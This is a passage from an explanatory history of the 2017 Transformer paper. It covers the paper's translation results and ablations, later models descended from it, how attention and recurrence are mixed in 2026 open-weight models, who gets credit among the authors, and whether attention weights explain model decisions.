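| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

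The clearest success was in translation into German, where even the base model beat every earlier system, including the ensembles. Training it took about a third as much computation as the least demanding rival with a listed figure. Shazeer had developed the mixture of experts, the best earlier single model in both languages, with other colleagues.

The claim that the Transformer took less computation to train holds only for some comparisons. The big model used about a fifth of the computation of the best earlier single model for French, but for German it used as much as Google's recurrent system and more than twice as much as the convolutional one. The base model used much less but had the lowest French score of all the systems compared. These figures are estimates, which the team calculated by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip.

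In the conference version of the paper, Vaswani and colleagues report an English-to-French BLEU score of 41.0, which beats the earlier single models but not the best ensemble. The abstract and results table of the current version give 41.8, which beats both, although one sentence in the text still has 41.0.

The conference's online record gives another pair of scores, 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French. Its abstract doesn't use the name Transformer, and it describes a model with 165 million parameters, whereas the final big model has 213 million. The conference most likely kept the abstract of an earlier draft. This would fit Parmar's recollection that the scores kept improving and that the last French result arrived about five minutes before the team submitted the paper. But the draft's French score is slightly higher than the conference paper's, so it probably came from a different training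 run or scoring method.

### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part contributed, the team changed the base model in one respect at a time and tested each version on a separate set of German translations from 2013. The unchanged model scored 25.8.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
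| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| 32 heads instead of eight | 25.4 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 |
| Small networks twice as wide | 26.2 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not memorize its examples. Label smoothing trains the network to give the right word a probability slightly below 100%. The team borrowed both techniques. In these tests, dropout helped more than multi-head attention, which helped the most of Shazeer's three proposals.

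If using a single head lowered the main test score by the same 0.9 points, the base model would have scored about 26.4, roughly level with the best ensemble and above every earlier single model. So multi-head attention probably accounts for most of the base model's lead over the ensembles, but not for its ability to compete with recurrent systems. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different sentences, and the team reported one score per variant with no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

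Jones said on the NVIDIA panel that the team was surprised when the model started to get better as they removed parts of it. None of the removals in the published table improved the score, so he was probably remembering parts the team removed before settling on the base model.

The table doesn't include a Transformer with LSTM layers in place of self-attention and everything else unchanged, which would have been the most direct test of Uszkoreit's proposal. The comparison with earlier systems shows that a network without recurrence could translate better than the best recurrent ones, but not how much of the advantage came from self-attention, because those systems also differed from the Transformer in size, training method and many other details.

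### How Uszkoreit presented the work in 2017

In his August post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit stressed translation quality and training speed, saying that the Transformer sped up training by up to a factor of ten. He also described two English sentences, with "it" referring to an animal in one and a street in the other. The two nouns differ in gender in French, so each needs a different pronoun. The Transformer translated both sentences correctly, while Google Translate's model at the time did not. One of the eight attention heads between the fifth and sixth layers gave more weight to the right noun in each case.

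He also wrote that the network beat all but one earlier approach at parsing, dividing a sentence into its grammatical phrases. The result was impressive for a model that the team had hardly adapted to the task, but he slightly overstated it. The paper lists two systems with higher scores, 93.3 and 93.0 against the Transformer's 92.7. At the end of the post he credited the research to all eight authors and did not single out his own part.

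Uszkoreit and Vaswani discussed the design in the podcast episode *Attention Is All You Need, with Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit*. They gave parallel computation as the reason for replacing both recurrent and convolutional networks, then spent most of the time on their intuitions about why self-attention works. According to the episode notes, the lower layers learn something like short runs of neighboring words, as a convolutional network does, and the higher layers learn more about meaning, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. In the example in Uszkoreit's post, the link between "it" and its noun also appears near the top of the encoder.

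The hosts added a correction about computing costs because the two guests had spoken without the paper in front of them and may have gotten some details wrong.

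## 2017 to 2026: later large models and the credit for them

The Transformer soon lost its lead in translation. In 2018 Mia Chen and colleagues at Google, among them Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, used several of its techniques, including multi-head attention and label smoothing, in a recurrent translation model. Their paper, *The Best of Both Worlds*, reports that this model beat the Transformer in both French and German, and that a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder did better still. Even so, nearly all later large language models descend from the Transformer. The amount of text and hardware that engineers could use to train it explains this better than its translation quality does.

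### From translation to language models

The 2017 decoder predicts the next word of a translation from the source sentence and the words before it. Without the source sentence, the same kind of network can predict the next word of any text. Training it then requires no human translations, because the correct next word is already in the text. A passage of 1,000 words provides about 1,000 predictions, and a Transformer, unlike an LSTM, can train on them all in parallel.

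Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs with Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The LSTMs predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) about as well as the Transformers near the start of a passage but stopped improving after about 100 tokens, while the Transformers kept improving with more context. This result supports Uszkoreit's argument about distant words better than the translation scores do. The team also found that prediction errors fell smoothly as model size, data and computation increased, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the big 2017 model, and took roughly 14,000 times as much computation to train.

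Google researchers took the first steps away from translation. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018), Peter Liu and colleagues, including Shazeer and Kaiser, trained a model to write the openings of Wikipedia articles from source documents. They dropped the encoder and used only the decoder, joining the sources and the article into one sequence. Since an input could have 11,000 tokens, they also reduced the computing resources that attention needed by limiting some layers to blocks of nearby tokens and compressing the keys and values in others.

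OpenAI's Alec Radford took up the Transformer after Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief researcher, suggested it. The first GPT (2018) used a decoder like Liu's, with learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines. Radford and colleagues trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly on each task they wanted it to do. When they replaced the Transformer with an LSTM, the average score fell by 5.6 points. This is close to the comparison missing from the 2017 paper, but it was uneven because the LSTM had one layer and the Transformer had twelve.

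Google's BERT, also from 2018, used the Transformer's encoder without its decoder. Jacob Devlin and colleagues hid some words in a text and trained the model to guess them from the words on both sides. This made BERT poorly suited to writing but useful for classifying text and matching it to questions. Google began using it in search the following year.

In his August 2017 post, Uszkoreit wrote that the team had already started applying the Transformer to images and video. He then worked with Parmar and others on the *Image Transformer* (2018), which generated pictures one pixel value at a time. The Vision Transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), classified pictures. It kept the 2017 encoder almost unchanged but cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a word. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares, so each head computes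 about 38,000 attention scores, compared with about 2.5 billion if each pixel were a separate token.

When the researchers trained the Vision Transformer on 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. With about 300 million images, it matched or beat the best of them and took less computation to train. Uszkoreit says he had seen something similar in search, where simpler networks overtook more elaborate ones given enough data. His TEDAI speaker biography lists the Vision Transformer paper among his works, and he is eleventh of its twelve authors. The paper marks six authors, but not Uszkoreit, as equal technical contributors, so it is better evidence that he was involved than that he led the work.

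### Why Google did not release a ChatGPT first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the Transformer paper. Uszkoreit told Levy that Google could realistically have had a model like GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or 2020. He thought the company had seen the potential, and that the harder question was why it did nothing with it.

Uszkoreit has partly explained the delay in two interviews. In a 2023 CNBC interview carried by NBC Connecticut, he said Google could not be as daring as a much smaller company, and that people should perhaps be grateful for this because they rely on its services every day. He told Ars Technica, in *ChatGPT's success could have come sooner, says former Google AI researcher* (2024), that there had been "a notion of conservatism" about products. But he also said that he and his colleagues had seen staggering results from language models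 around the time of the paper and still weren't confident that these would make a compelling product. By his account, both the company's caution and the researchers' doubts contributed to the delay.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Levy that going first might not have worked out as well, because Google could do more once people had seen how the technology worked. He was defending the company's decision after the fact, so his explanation doesn't show that Google waited for that reason in 2019 or 2020.

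The chatbot Meena is better evidence of caution. Shazeer and a colleague built it in 2020, and Google refused to release it because of safety and product risks, according to Yicai's *Transformer Pioneer Leaves Google for OpenAI* (2026). Shazeer evidently did not share the doubts that Uszkoreit remembers. Around the time of the 2017 paper, he proposed that Google abandon its search index and train a huge Transformer instead, which even Kaiser thought was ridiculous. His proposal also counts against OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's view that nobody at Google realized what the Transformer meant.

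### Attention and recurrence in 2026

For a text of a million tokens, full self-attention has to compare about a trillion pairs in each head. The designers of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), call attention the dominant bottleneck at such lengths. They nevertheless kept the Transformer and changed its attention in two ways:

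1. Some layers merge the keys and values of neighboring tokens into shorter summaries. A fast scoring step picks the most relevant summaries, and the model runs attention on these and on a small window of recent tokens.
2. Other layers merge much larger groups of tokens, which leaves few enough summaries for the model to attend to all of them.

With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for keys and values.

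Other developers have brought recurrence back. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models use layers that keep a fixed-size table W instead of a growing list of keys and values. It is the table from the fast-weight networks of 1991, with a better rule for updating it. In slightly simplified form, for a new token with key k and value v:

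W′ = αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ

The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The faded table already returns αWk for the key k, and the model adds only the difference between that and the new value v. If k has length 1 and β is 1, the new table returns exactly v for that key. A plain sum would return v plus what the table already returned. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had proposed this kind of correction in 2021, in the same paper that connected the 1991 design to self-attention.

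Uszkoreit's main objection to LSTMs was that they had to train one word at a time. The newer layers mostly avoid this. They don't pass the table through a squashing function such as σ between tokens, so a program can combine the updates for a whole block of tokens by multiplying matrices. But a fixed-size table still blends its contents, and the model cannot look up an individual token in it, so designers keep some attention layers.

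Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compared 11 of the highest-ranked open-weight models in September 2026. These six show the range:

| Model | Layers with a fixed-size table | Layers with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
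| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | None | All 70, of which 60 cover only nearby tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | All, with compressed keys and values |
| K2-Horizon | None | All, covering every earlier token |

All 11 models use attention. Six use it throughout, and five also include recurrent layers. Tan and colleagues also classified 58 model releases since 2022. They found no hybrids among the 6 from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. These counts overstate the return of recurrence because they include models that mix only different kinds of attention. MiniMax moved in the other direction, replacing a mixture of linear and full attention with full attention alone. It later limited attention in most layers to selected parts of the text.

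According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), designs with no softmax attention, such as Mamba and RWKV, have stayed below 15 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A large model might work without attention, but developers have not yet shown that one can compete with the leading models.

The title "Attention Is All You Need" therefore holds up in a limited sense. K2-Horizon, a leading open-weight model, still relates the tokens of a text by attention alone, though it also needs the small feed-forward networks and position information that the 2017 Transformer had. In Kimi K3, most layers use recurrence instead. Comparing the two cannot establish which design is better, because the models also differ in size and training. The comparison also covers only published designs, and Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind two closed models,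 Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

### The search for a successor

Aidan Gomez says he has wanted something better than the Transformer since the day after the team submitted the paper. At the 2024 NVIDIA event, which VentureBeat covered, he said "the world needs something better than Transformers". He told the outlet afterward that long texts were too expensive to process and that models probably had far more parameters than they needed. Jones said that a replacement would have to be "clearly, obviously better" because so much of the industry had settled on the original. The hybrids of 2026 fit Jones's point, because their designers replaced some of the attention layers and kept the rest of the Transformer.

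Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google, where he helped lead the Gemini models, for OpenAI. Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion less than two years earlier to bring him and a team of researchers back from his startup, Character.AI (Dey and Cai, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, named him head of architecture research. He will work on new architectures and further development of the Transformer, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (Long Yue, *Google Genius Shazeer Moves to OpenAI, Hailed as "Father of the Transformer"*, 2026). Vaswani also changed jobs that month, when NVIDIA hired the team from his company, Essential AI (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Uszkoreit had left Google in 2021 to found Inceptive, which uses AI to design RNA molecules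 for medicine.

### Who gets the credit

When Ars Technica asked Uszkoreit about his main contribution to the 2017 paper, he referred to its footnote and his proposal to replace recurrence. He said this could be more efficient "and, as a result, also more effective". His answer is slightly more modest than the footnote, which also credits him with starting the effort to test the idea.

He also warned against the story that one paper started everything. He said people like such stories, but the Transformer came from "a long series of works by some of us and many others". Earlier work on attention by Bahdanau, Cheng and others supports this. Uszkoreit added that his own team had worked on attention for years before the paper, but his published work confirms only about one year of this, starting with the 2016 experiment.

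News reports usually give the most credit to the person they are about. CNBC's article on its interview with Uszkoreit opens by crediting him with "an idea that would eventually make generative artificial intelligence possible" and describes self-attention as a new method he suggested in 2017. The article leaves out earlier work on self-attention, including his own, and what his co-authors built. Levy also begins with Uszkoreit, but he interviewed all eight authors and describes what the others did, including Shazeer's rewrite of the code. The Financial Times opens with Uszkoreit and Vaswani together.

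Reports on Shazeer's 2026 move put him at the center instead. The headlines of Long's article and Huxiu's *Google's Father of the Transformer Moves to OpenAI* (2026) both call him the "father of the Transformer", but in the text Long calls him one of the paper's core authors and Huxiu mentions his seven co-authors. Yicai describes him as one of the larger contributors among the eight, The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) uses "co-inventor", and Dey and Cai write only "a co-author".

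Shazeer has a strong claim to much of the Transformer's design, since he proposed its scoring formula and its multiple heads. He also helped pioneer the mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use this method, which was not part of the 2017 Transformer, so his influence on current models extends beyond the paper. But he joined a project that Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Polosukhin had started, which the "father" headlines omit, and neither Long nor Yicai mentions Uszkoreit.

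### Can attention explain a model's decisions?

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, besides its benefits for speed and quality, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", because anyone can look up how much weight each word gives to the others. In his blog post, Uszkoreit wrote that the weights for "it" in the animal and street sentences reflected which noun the network chose and gave some insight into how it made that choice.

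The example shows a link between the weights and the translation, but not that the weights caused the choice. His picture came from late in the encoder, where the vector for "animal" already contained information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. The weight also doesn't show which part of that information the later layers use.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested the general idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mostly on recurrent networks with attention. They could often find very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction, and the learned weights often matched other measures of a word's importance poorly. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the learned weights can still be meaningful when other weights are possible. Their objection is reasonable,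 but attention weights are still only a clue that researchers have to check by other means.

Checking has also become harder as models have grown. The 2017 base model's encoder had 48 attention heads, and GPT-3 had 9,216. In Kimi K3, three of every four layers store no separate entry for each token, so they do not directly produce the kind of picture Uszkoreit showed.

In 2024 Uszkoreit told Marche in an interview for The New Yorker that systems like these will elude our understanding. The problems with attention weights do not justify such a broad prediction, because researchers can also alter a model's internal vectors and measure how its output changes.
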